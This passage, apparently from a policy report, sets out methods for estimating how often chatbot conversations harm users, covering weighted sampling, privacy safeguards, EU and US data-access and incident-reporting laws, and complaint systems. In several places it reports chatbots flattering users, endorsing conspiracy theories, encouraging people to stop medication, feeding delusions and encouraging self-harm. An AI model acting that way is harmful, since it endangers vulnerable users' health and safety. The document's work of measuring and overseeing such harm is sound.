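| Score | Users | Users read | Weight | Cases found | Estimated cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 400 | 800 |
| 5–8 | 9,000 | 1,500 | 6 | 75 | 450 |
| 1–4 | 90,000 | 3,000 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
| 0 | 900,000 | 5,000 | 180 | 1 | 180 |
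| **All** | **1,000,000** | **10,000** | – | **481** | **1,580** |

The estimated prevalence is 1,580 / 1,000,000, or 0.16%. Without the weights, the 481 cases among 10,000 users would give a rate of 4.8%, about 30 times too high.

The estimate does not depend on an assumed sensitivity or specificity for the classifier. If the classifier is poor, more cases will be in the lower strata and the estimate will be less precise, but it will not be biased as long as the human labels are right.

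The lowest stratum is worth sampling even though 5,000 readings there produced only one case. It contains 90% of the users, and it may include people who hint at suicide in unusual words or in a language the classifier handles badly. If reviewers had read only conversations from users with scores of 5 or more, the estimate would have been 1,250, missing a fifth of the total.

The lowest stratum is also the main source of uncertainty. The standard error of the total is about 197, and 83% of the variance comes from the single case found in that stratum. One case in 5,000 readings is compatible with about five to 1,000 cases among the stratum's 900,000 users. Reading 20,000 instead would halve the stratum's standard error.

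Even so, the stratified design is much more efficient than reading the conversations of 10,000 users chosen without regard to score. That sample would contain about 16 cases, with a coefficient of variation of 25%, compared with 12% for the stratified design. At five minutes per user, either design would take more than 800 hours of reading.

Human readers make mistakes too. If they wrongly labelled one in 1,000 users in the lowest stratum as a case, they would add about 900 false cases to the estimate. A second reader should check every case found in the lower strata, which takes little time because there are so few of them. A second reader should also check a random sample of the users labelled as non-cases, to find cases the first reader missed.

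Reviewers often disagree when they judge replies. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals*, the researchers' agreement beyond chance was 0.613 among themselves and 0.566 with the software. If reviewers disagree about what counts as encouraging suicide, no formula can correct the estimate until someone settles the definition.

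### One user, many conversations

A company may want to estimate both the number of bad conversations and the number of users who had one. Bad conversations cluster by user, much as cases cluster by hospital.

Suppose a random sample of 10,000 users contains 12 people who had conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm. Eight of them had one such conversation and four had eight each, making 40 in total. Treating the 40 as independent gives a standard error of √40, or 6.3. If analysts add up the conversations for each user first, as NEISS analysts do for each hospital, the standard error is:

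√(8 × 1² + 4 × 8²) = √264 ≈ 16.2

The correct standard error is 2.6 times as large, and the coefficient of variation rises from 16% to 41%. If the same users can appear in the sample in several weeks, analysts also have to group each user's weeks together when calculating the standard error of a yearly average.

### What breaks a time series

A biased rate, like an incident list, can still reveal a trend if the bias stays the same. With a specificity of 99.9%, if the true prevalence doubled from 0.15% to 0.3%, the share of users flagged would rise by 57%. That understates the increase but gets the direction right, although several common changes can make the direction wrong too.

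If a new classifier had a specificity of 99.8% and the old one 99.9%, the share of conversations flagged would rise by more than 40% without any change in what users wrote. The company should run both classifiers on the same conversations for several months, just as CPSC ran its old and new hospital samples side by side. Human labels from both periods are another check if the readers use the same definition. Each year, the readers should relabel some of the previous year's conversations, mixed in with new ones, to show whether their standards have shifted.

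If a new model starts asking distressed users directly whether they are thinking about suicide, more of them may say so explicitly. The rate of explicit signs would then rise even if the new model were safer. Testing the old and new models on the same simulated users, as Transluce does, can show how their replies differ, but not how real users will respond to the change.

A company's reported rate can change because its mix of users changes. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that since August the company has automatically moved users to a separate version if they give an age of 13 to 17 or its software estimates that they are under 18. Suppose teenagers make up 10% of users and 0.4% of them show signs of suicidal planning, compared with 0.12% of adults. The overall rate is 0.148%. If the company then reports only on the main version, the reported rate falls to 0.12%, a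 drop of 19%, even though nobody's behaviour has changed.

Analysts can correct for this by calculating a rate for each age group and combining the rates in the same proportions every year. They should do the same for country and language. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's users are becoming more global and diverse. A classifier that works well in English may work badly in other languages, and Sharma and colleagues tested theirs against human ratings only in English.

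Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, rising sharply around June 2025.

The rise came at about the same time as the release of two new Claude models, but it took several months, so the release alone can't explain it. Conversations on personal topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in the chatbot, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As the models improved, fewer users may also have left ratings to complain about ordinary mistakes, which would make disempowerment a larger share of the rated conversations. The researchers could not separate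 these causes. A small random sample of ordinary conversations, labelled every month before the company deleted them, would have ruled out changes in who leaves ratings and why as an explanation.

### Conversations flagged for action

AI companies already employ people to read worrying conversations, but mainly to decide how to respond. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company looks for users who may be planning violence. Software flags an account or conversation, and trained reviewers assess it in context. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for further investigation. If they find an imminent and credible threat to others, OpenAI informs the police.

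This process rightly concentrates on the most alarming cases, so its results can't be used on their own to estimate prevalence. The reviewers see only what the software flags, and they may not see all of that. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up.

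Suppose the software flags 20,000 conversations a week, and reviewers have time to read the 2,000 with the highest scores and find that 1,200 need action. The company then doubles the team, which also reads the next 2,000 and finds another 800. The recorded number of serious cases has risen 67%, from 1,200 to 2,000, only because the company hired more people.

When a company acts on the cases it finds, it also changes who is left to study. A banned user disappears from later samples and may move to another company's chatbot. The first company's measured rate then falls, although the person may be in as much danger as before.

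Counts of alerts to parents have similar problems. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), parents who have linked their account to their child's may receive an alert if software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. For Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts and received no alerts.

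OpenAI disputes the test, telling Reuters that alerts can take several hours to become active after parents link the accounts and that most of the tests may have ended before then. According to 凤凰网, the testers replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations. Whichever side is right, the number of alerts depends on how soon the system starts working and how much evidence triggers an alert. Shortening the delay would increase alerts even if no more teenagers were in distress.

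Flagged conversations still help a company discover new kinds of harm and find people to interview. The company can study them alongside the random sample but give them a weight of zero in its estimates, as CPSC did with its extra children's hospitals. Reviewers of the random sample will occasionally find someone in immediate danger. They should record the label first, then pass the case to the safety team, and keep the user in the estimate whatever the team decides.

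## Getting data from the companies

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether 0.15% of its weekly users really write about suicidal plans, because only the company holds the conversations. A monitoring system needs four kinds of data from AI companies, listed here from least to most sensitive:

| Data | Example | Main obstacles | Possible arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of users | Weekly users by age group and country | Trade secrets; unreliable ages | Publication, with noise added to small counts |
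| Rates with methods | Share of users who write about suicidal plans, with the sample size and error rates | Blame; lawsuits | Publication by all companies at once; limited legal protection |
| Random samples of conversations | One week's conversations from 10,000 users | Privacy; deletion | A secure research room, or queries that the company runs under audit |
| Links to health outcomes | Whether those users later went to hospital | Health-data law | A trusted third party |

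### Counts of users

User counts can reveal a company's business plans, though not what anyone wrote, so a company might object to releasing them. A rival could learn from weekly figures that a companion app was growing quickly among young Brazilians. This objection is reasonable for a small company but weaker for OpenAI, which announces its user totals. Publishing the figures three months late would make them less useful to rivals and would hardly affect surveillance.

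Age is harder to report, because teenagers can lie about it and privacy law discourages companies from keeping records of it. In *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises platforms not to rely solely on the EU's child-protection rules for platforms to justify permanently storing users' estimated ages. A company could instead add each user to an age-group total and then discard the individual estimate.

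Small counts can also expose people. If a table shows one 13-year-old in Malta with signs of suicidal planning, a classmate might guess who it is. *Differential privacy*, which the US Census Bureau used for the 2020 census, reduces this risk by adding a random number to each count. In its simplest form, 95% of the errors are smaller than:

ln(20) / ε ≈ 3 / ε

The privacy setting ε limits how much the published figure can reveal about any one person. A smaller ε gives more privacy but adds more noise to the figure. With ε = 0.5, the resulting error is usually below 6, which matters for a count of 40 but not for one of 40,000.

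Each additional publication weakens the protection. If a company publishes the count every week for a year and wants the same total protection for someone who appears in all 52 counts, it has to divide ε by 52, which raises the usual error to about 312. A monitor should therefore decide in advance which few figures it needs and how often it needs them.

### Rates and the risk of blame

OpenAI's 2025 figures show why a company might prefer not to publish rates. OpenAI's rate of 0.15% amounted to 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The press reported that more than a million people a week talked to ChatGPT about suicide, while companies that had published nothing got no such headlines.

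Measurements can also become evidence in court. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company in 2025 after his suicide. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, and they argue that the company therefore knew he was in danger. A company without such software would have no flags to disclose, so a cautious lawyer might advise against building it.

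US hospitals had a similar problem with medical errors. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, plaintiffs generally can't use the analyses that hospitals prepare for designated safety organisations, but they can still obtain the patient's original medical record. A law for chatbots could likewise protect a company's random sample and the estimates based on it, while still letting a victim's family obtain the chat history. The law should not protect a company that finds a serious danger and does nothing about it.

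In aviation, the agency that collects safety reports is separate from the one that punishes violations. NASA receives confidential safety reports from pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days.

Legal protection would not prevent bad headlines, but requiring every large company to publish on the same day, with the same case definition, would at least stop the most open company from looking like the most dangerous one. Companies can publish the sample size, the error rates and the number of conversations read by human reviewers while keeping their classifiers secret, since they may object that describing the classifiers would help users evade them.

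### Random samples of conversations

Some people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. Removing their names gives them little protection, because a conversation that mentions a job, a village and a recent divorce may still identify the writer. People, including those the chatbot was helping, might also stop confiding in it if they knew that researchers could read their conversations. These are good reasons to let as few people as possible read the conversations and to keep the conversations where they are already stored.

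Companies could share data through a *secure research room*, which may be a physical room or a remote connection. Researchers can read and analyse the data but can't copy it, and staff check every table before releasing it. National statistics offices have long given researchers access to tax and census records this way.

Another method is to send companies a program to run on their own data. In Sentinel, the US drug-safety system, the Food and Drug Administration sends a program to health insurers and hospital groups, which run it on their own computers and return only totals. England's OpenSAFELY lets researchers write their code using invented records, then runs it on real patient records and publishes a log of what it ran. An organization monitoring chatbots could send every company the same classifier and get back the number of users at each score. Trained people would still have to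 read a subsample of conversations in a secure room to find the classifier's mistakes.

Either arrangement depends on the company supplying complete data. In 2021, Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to academics left out about half of its US users. The academics had worked with the data for more than a year.

Auditors could use secret test accounts to check whether a company has left accounts off its list. If the company left out a random 10% of its accounts, the chance that 50 test accounts would all be on the list is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). The check doesn't work if the company can recognise the test accounts, or if it leaves out a kind of user that they don't resemble.

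Samples can also miss chats that users have deleted. OpenAI's policy is to erase chats within 30 days after a user deletes them, with some exceptions. This protects people from hackers, abusive partners and lawyers, so a monitor should not ask companies to keep everything. But if someone deletes a frightening conversation the next morning, it may be missing from the sample. Drawing the sample every day and keeping only the human labels would lose fewer of these cases without building up an archive of private conversations.

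### Links to health outcomes

To find out what happened to users after their conversations, someone has to combine the company's logs with hospital or death records. EU law generally requires explicit consent or another specific legal basis, such as a research law with safeguards, for using health data. US health-privacy law restricts what hospitals can release, though it usually doesn't cover chatbot companies. These restrictions are justified because a leak of the combined records would reveal both what people had told the chatbot and what illnesses they had.

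A trusted third party, such as a national statistics office, can keep the two kinds of information apart:

1. The company draws a random sample of users and sends the third party their contact details, each with a random code. It sends no conversations.
2. The hospitals' data office sends the contact details of patients treated for self-harm, with codes of its own.
3. The third party matches the people, keeps a list of paired codes and deletes the contact details.
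4. Analysts in a secure room receive the paired codes, the company's labels and the dates of treatment, but no names.

The matching will miss people who gave the company a false name or a spare email address. Suppose 10,000 of 1 million sampled users had conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, and 30 of them later needed treatment, compared with 990 of the other 990,000. The true rates are 30 and 10 per 10,000. If the third party can match 60% of the patients in both groups, analysts will see rates of 18 and 6, which are too low but still have a ratio of three to one. If it can match only 40% of patients in the first group, because people hide their identity when they discuss self-harm, that group's rate will fall to 12 and the ratio to two to one.

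### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, gives researchers a legal route to such data. It has stricter rules for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, with extra duties from January 2027 (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in this tier, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (*ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*), and companion apps remain outside it.

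Article 40(4) of the DSA lets "vetted researchers" request data that a company doesn't publish. European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the conditions:

- **Who may apply.** Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must show that they can keep the data secure, and commit to publishing their results free of charge. Researchers outside the EU may apply if they meet the same conditions, according to *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*.
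- **For what.** The research must help to detect or understand "systemic risks" in the EU, or assess what the company does about them. The risks include harm to minors, public health and people's physical and mental well-being, so a study of chatbots and self-harm should qualify.
- **Who decides.** The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides within 80 working days, but may extend the deadline. For OpenAI, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply through their own country's regulator, but it gives only an initial assessment.

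If the Irish regulator approves an application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that states how the researchers will get the data, such as by receiving a copy or working in a secure environment. The company can ask for changes, for instance because it doesn't have the data or because disclosure would endanger trade secrets. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, commercial concerns may justify tighter security but not automatic refusal. The company can also ask the regulator to take part in mediation, but the regulator may decline and still makes the final decision on any changes.

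Article 40(4) suits a single research project better than a permanent monitor, which needs the same data every year. Researchers would have to request several years of data at once or keep reapplying. The Commission and the Irish regulator could avoid this by using Article 40(1), which lets them demand the data they need to check whether a company is complying with the law.

Article 40(12) gives a wider group of researchers, including those at non-profits, access to data that is public on a service's interface. This helps people who study social media posts but is of little use for studying ChatGPT, where almost all conversations are private.

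### Whether the designation covers private conversations

The Commission has not clearly said whether the new duties cover conversations in which someone confides in ChatGPT. In its announcement, it calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine and says it can investigate the functions behind the service and, "where applicable, any related system", but it doesn't mention private conversations. Two days after the announcement, the legal scholar Tobias Mast noted that the decision itself was still unpublished (Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*).

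There are good arguments for a narrow reading. The designation rests on the 159.1 million people who used ChatGPT's search function each month. OpenAI specified that an earlier figure did not cover "ChatGPT use as a whole" (Euronews, 2025). *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) gives an example, based on Politico's reporting, in which the DSA should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not when the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for.

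The Commission has also treated the parts of a hybrid service differently before. In January 2026 it designated WhatsApp because of its public Channels, and the European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) states that private messaging remains "explicitly excluded". But unlike WhatsApp messages, which pass between people, ChatGPT conversations have the company's own product on one side, and the ChatGPT announcement contains no such exclusion.

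The designation can be read broadly because it doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. The Commission's mention of mental well-being fits this reading, since risks to well-being arise mostly in conversation. But a duty to assess the risks of chat does not automatically give researchers a right to read the chats. OpenAI could contest a request for them, and the dispute might end in court.

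Researchers would have the strongest case if they asked for conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web. That sample would miss many people who only talk about their feelings, and it could produce a false trend. Suppose ChatGPT searches the web in 30% of conversations about suicide one year and 45% the next because OpenAI has changed the product. The number of conversations about suicide in the sample would grow by half even if users wrote the same things.

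### Refusals and delays on social media

Social media researchers have already found that companies can withdraw access they once gave freely. Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X, formerly Twitter, ended its free data service for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed its research tool CrowdTangle a year later. The DSA made access a legal duty, but the Weizenbaum Institute reports that in the first year researchers who asked for public data faced inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data.

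Requests for non-public data have been slow for other reasons. Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi wanted to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election, and applied for TikTok data on the day the EU's application portal opened in October 2025. The Irish regulator refused in February 2026, finding that the team had failed five of seven criteria. They had not proved that they were university researchers, because they sent documents in a language that the regulator does not officially use. They describe the refusal in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), and now advise applicants to treat the application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

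Other early applicants also struggled. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, but the applicants withdrew six of them, according to PPC Land (2026). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators across the EU were assessing 49 applications in May 2026. Much of the work falls on Ireland, whose regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then designated, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). The route has worked for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, which is using vetted access to study how Google's AI summaries affect news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine.

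A team that applies for ChatGPT data in early January 2027 can expect a decision in late April at the earliest, possibly followed by months of amendment requests and mediation. If OpenAI refused to comply, enforcement could take years. In December 2025, more than two years after designating X, the Commission fined it €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data. PPC Land notes that the DSA sets no deadline for concluding such cases.

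The DSA also requires yearly risk assessments and independent audits, which companies must publish. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, call these documents legalistic, long and often hard to understand. They also appear late, because a company can wait until three months after it receives the audit. The first platforms, designated in April 2023, published theirs in November 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first assessment would appear in spring 2028. The law does not require it to include a harm rate with a sample size and error rates, though the Commission could press for one.

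### Laws that require companies to report harm

Several laws require AI companies to report incidents without waiting for a researcher to ask:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay | No, authorities must keep reports confidential |
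| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | National authorities, within 15 days, or 10 for a death | Not routinely |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of crisis referrals; safety procedures | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, yearly from July 2027 | Yes |
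| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Yearly report by the office |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closest to covering a suicide linked to a chatbot. It has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. It covers incidents that lead "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to someone's health, and the EU's voluntary code of practice for companies covered by the article explicitly includes mental health. But each company has to judge whether its model played a part, and two companies could judge the same death differently. In addition, many companion apps run on smaller models that the article doesn't cover.

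Article 73 will cover few chatbots, because the EU's high-risk list consists mainly of uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 push them back to as late as December 2027 for most uses.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns disasters. The critical safety incidents it covers include harm from a *catastrophic risk*, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. They also include injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. A thousand separate suicides after conversations with a chatbot would not meet the definition of a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, follows a similar approach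 and takes effect in January 2027.

SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, is the only one of these laws that is aimed at companion chatbots or will produce regular public figures on suicide. Operators will have to report how often they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, but not how many users they had, how many conversations went badly or whether anyone was hurt. Suppose an app reports 10,000 referrals one year and 15,000 the next. Its users might be in more distress, its user base might have grown by half, or its software might have become better at detecting suicidal messages. California could remove much of this ambiguity by also requiring user counts and the results of a labelled random sample of conversations.

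Suppose a 15-year-old in California becomes dependent on a small companion app, hurts herself and recovers in hospital. The five laws would produce a record only if the chatbot had referred her to a crisis line, in which case the app's operator would count the referral in its yearly total. If a man lost his job because of a delusion that a chatbot encouraged, the laws would produce no record unless the harm to his health was serious and the company learned of it.

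Companies usually don't learn of such cases, so mandatory reports have the same basic weakness as a news-based list. The chance that a case is included is unknown, and it rises whenever families become more likely to complain to the company.

### Logs that users donate

Researchers can bypass the companies by asking users for their conversations, since ChatGPT lets people download their history. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a March 2026 study of delusional conversations, used data obtained this way. The data averaged more than 20,000 messages per participant, far more detail than a survey or medical record could provide.

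People who had deleted their conversations could not take part, and people who still believed their delusions had little reason to. The researchers found signs of delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages, but all 19 users said that a chatbot had harmed them, so this figure does not represent the public.

A better design would ask members of a random panel to donate their chat histories. Of the 5,119 people in Pew's February 2026 survey, about 2,500 used chatbots, including about 500 who used them for emotional support. Suppose 10% of the support-seekers and 22.5% of the other 2,000 users agreed to donate. Researchers would receive 50 histories from support-seekers and 450 from others. Support-seekers would then make up 20% of the users but only 10% of the donors.

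Because everyone answered the survey, analysts can correct this by giving each support-seeker a weight of 10 and each of the other donors a weight of 4.4. They can't correct for differences that the survey didn't measure. If the support-seekers with the most disturbing conversations are the least willing to share them, the estimate will still be too low.

With 500 histories, researchers could estimate how often chatbots flatter users or discuss their mental health, but a harm that affects 1 in 1,000 users would probably not appear. Software on the donor's computer could score the conversations and send only the results, which might persuade more people to take part. Friends and relatives mentioned in the conversations have not consented, so researchers should remove details about them before storing the text.

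### Court records

Courts can force companies to hand over internal messages, safety tests and other material they would not volunteer. The Raine complaint, for instance, cites 377 flags that OpenAI's software raised when it detected signs of danger in the boy's conversations, which no survey could have revealed.

Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots are an even more selective source than the news. A case reaches court only if the family finds the conversations, wants to sue and persuades a lawyer that the case can be won. Lawyers quote the passages that help their side. Judges often keep the rest confidential, and many cases settle before trial. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits, so much of the evidence may never become public.

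A copyright case has produced data closer to what a monitor needs. The *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI, and in November 2025 a judge ordered the company to give their lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had drawn them at random from about two years of use. It objected that almost all of them were irrelevant to the case and that handing them over would violate users' privacy, but a higher judge upheld the order in January 2026. The lawyers can use the conversations only for the lawsuit, so they can't use them to estimate harm rates. The order shows a company can draw a large random sample and remove identifying details when a court requires it.

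Settlements could also require companies to give researchers regular access to data. The 1998 agreement between US states and tobacco companies made the companies publish millions of internal documents, which researchers still use. In August 2026, Meta agreed to new protections for teenagers as part of a settlement that still needed court approval. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work. A settlement with an AI company could make independent checks possible by requiring the company to let outside researchers label a random sample of conversations every year.

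## Combining samples with voluntary reports in one system

Even yearly samples from every company would be slow to reveal a new kind of harm, because reviewers label only harms that fit their case definition. Drug-safety agencies fill this gap with *spontaneous reports*, which are unsolicited reports from patients, relatives, doctors and companies.

### Reports raise questions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts reports of side effects without requiring proof that the drug caused them. Its *Drug Adverse Event Overview* warns that publicity can affect whether people report an event, and that the reports cannot be used to estimate how often it occurs. The agency notes elsewhere that some events appear twice because the patient and the manufacturer both report them.

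Voluntary reports are still useful for deciding what to investigate. The FDA and the CDC jointly run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), where analysts look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how doctors noticed heart inflammation in people who had received COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers later analysed VAERS reports and found that the raised risk appeared to be limited to younger men.

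A common tool for this work is the *proportional reporting ratio*, which compares the share of one product's reports that mention a problem with the share for other products. Suppose 30 of 1,000 reports about one chatbot mention delusions, compared with 50 of 5,000 reports about all the others:

(30 / 1,000) / (50 / 5,000) = 3% / 1% = 3

The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 4.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It also easily meets a common drug safety rule, which is to look into a ratio of 2 or more if it rests on at least three reports and passes a basic statistical test.

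Delusions make up a larger share of this chatbot's reports, but the calculation doesn't include the number of users, so they may not affect a larger share of its users.

Publicity alone can produce the same ratio. Suppose 10 of the chatbot's 980 reports mentioned delusions, about 1%, the same share as for its rivals. A newspaper then describes a man who became deluded while using it, which prompts 20 other users to report delusions they had months ago. The chatbot now has 30 such reports out of 1,000, or 3%, and a ratio of 3, although it is no more dangerous than before.

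Unrelated complaints can hide a real problem. If the company raised its prices and 2,000 angry customers used the same form, the share of reports about delusions would fall from 30 in 1,000 to 30 in 3,000, and the ratio would fall to 1. The ratio would also be 1 if every chatbot caused delusions equally often, so analysts need to compare each chatbot with its own past as well as with other chatbots.

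Recording when each report arrived lets them partly check whether publicity raised the ratio. If the ratio was already 3 before the newspaper story, the story can't have caused it.

### A reporting system for AI

Dai and colleagues propose a similar system for AI, which they call *aggregated individual reporting*. People who use or are affected by a particular AI system report bad experiences, analysts look for patterns as the reports accumulate, and certain patterns trigger action.

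Their main example is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. Users complained on social media that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this problem was easy to demonstrate in a funny or shocking post. Accounts of ChatGPT feeding people's "spiritual delusions" appeared on Reddit around the same time, but they had not led to a comparable response when the proposal came out that June. A formal system would collect both kinds of report, including those that would not make a funny or shocking post.

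Collecting reports achieves little if nobody analyses them together. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a reply. Academics have found worrying patterns in the Bureau's complaint database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that resulted from the database as a whole.

Analysts who check for patterns every week will also find some that are due to chance. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93% (1 − 0.95⁵²). With ten chatbots and 20 kinds of harm, analysts would run 200 checks a week and get about ten false alarms each week. Dai and colleagues recommend *sequential tests*, which set a stricter threshold so that the overall risk of a false alarm stays low however often analysts look.

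Some people might send false reports to manipulate the monitoring system, and others might never hear of it. A company that runs its own monitoring system can withdraw a bad update quickly, but it can also ignore the results. An outside group has less information and may run out of money.

### How few people complain

Consumer fraud shows how few victims a reporting system may reach. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, used three US surveys from 2005 to 2017. Only 4.8% of victims had complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that handles complaints about companies. Fewer than 3% had complained to a government agency.

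About 20% of people cheated by debt-relief schemes complained to one of these bodies, compared with less than 1% of those who bought fraudulent weight-loss products. At those rates, 100 complaints about each type of fraud would correspond to about 500 victims of debt-relief schemes and more than 10,000 victims of weight-loss fraud.

More encouragingly, Anderson found that the share of victims who complained to anyone beyond family and friends, including the seller, was about 45% in all three surveys. People's willingness to complain may therefore be fairly stable for familiar problems. Chatbot harm is new, so its reporting rate is more likely to change as people learn about it.

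A better form can change the number of complaints too. In October 2020, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) cut its online complaint form from seven steps to two. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) found that completed complaints rose by 28% in the following month, although site visits did not increase. More people also gave their age, their location and the company's name. A chatbot monitor should use such a form, but it should show visitors the old or new version at random for a few weeks to measure how much the change affects the number of reports.

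Making it easier to complain didn't remove the differences in complaint rates between groups. Grosz and Raval cite earlier research on nine fraud cases, in which victims from heavily Black and Latino areas were about half as likely to complain as those from heavily White areas. After the redesign, complaints rose slightly less among Black and Latino consumers than among White and Asian ones.

Estimates that correct for unreported cases can span a wide range. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*, the FTC estimates that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion.

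Some reporting systems catch nearly all incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to US aviation authorities. Pilots, airports and air traffic controllers can all report a bird strike, and it may leave a visible dent, but a private conversation with an AI has no such witnesses.

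### Estimating missing cases from two lists

Two incomplete lists can provide an estimate of how many cases are on neither. The method, *capture–recapture*, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose a hospital survey finds 60 cases of self-harm after a chatbot encouraged it, a public reporting form receives 40, and 12 people are on both lists. The hospital survey found 12 of the form's 40 cases, or 30%. If it found 30% of all cases, there were 200:

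60 × 40 / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 88 different people (60 + 40 − 12), so an estimated 112 more people are on neither. The 95% confidence interval for the estimated total of 200 is wide, roughly 115 to 285, because the estimate depends on only 12 matches.

The method works only if being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Lists compiled from the same news stories don't meet this condition. Mengesha and colleagues write that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably draw on substantially overlapping sources, so both are likely to include a famous case and miss an unpublicised one.

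Suppose there really are 200 cases, of which newspapers cover 50:

| | In the news | Not in the news | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| On list A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| On list B | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Expected on both | 24 | 1.3 | 25.3 |

Both lists are as long as before, but they now share about 25 cases instead of 12. The estimate is 60 × 40 / 25.3, or about 95, less than half the true number. An analyst who saw the large overlap might wrongly conclude that the lists were nearly complete.

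Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the analyst missed three of the original 12 matches because people used different names, the estimate would rise from 200 to 267. Hospital interviews and death records would be a particularly bad pair, since people who die before reaching hospital can't appear in both.

A hospital sample and a public form are a better pair, but they aren't fully independent either. A nurse who asks about chatbots might tell the patient about the form, and people with severe injuries are more likely to be on both lists. Analysts should therefore make a separate estimate for each level of severity. They should also weight the hospital cases if they want a national total. No version of the method can count people who had no chance of being on either list, such as a man who still believes his delusion and has never seen a doctor.

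### Checking the estimate of 4 million unsafe conversations

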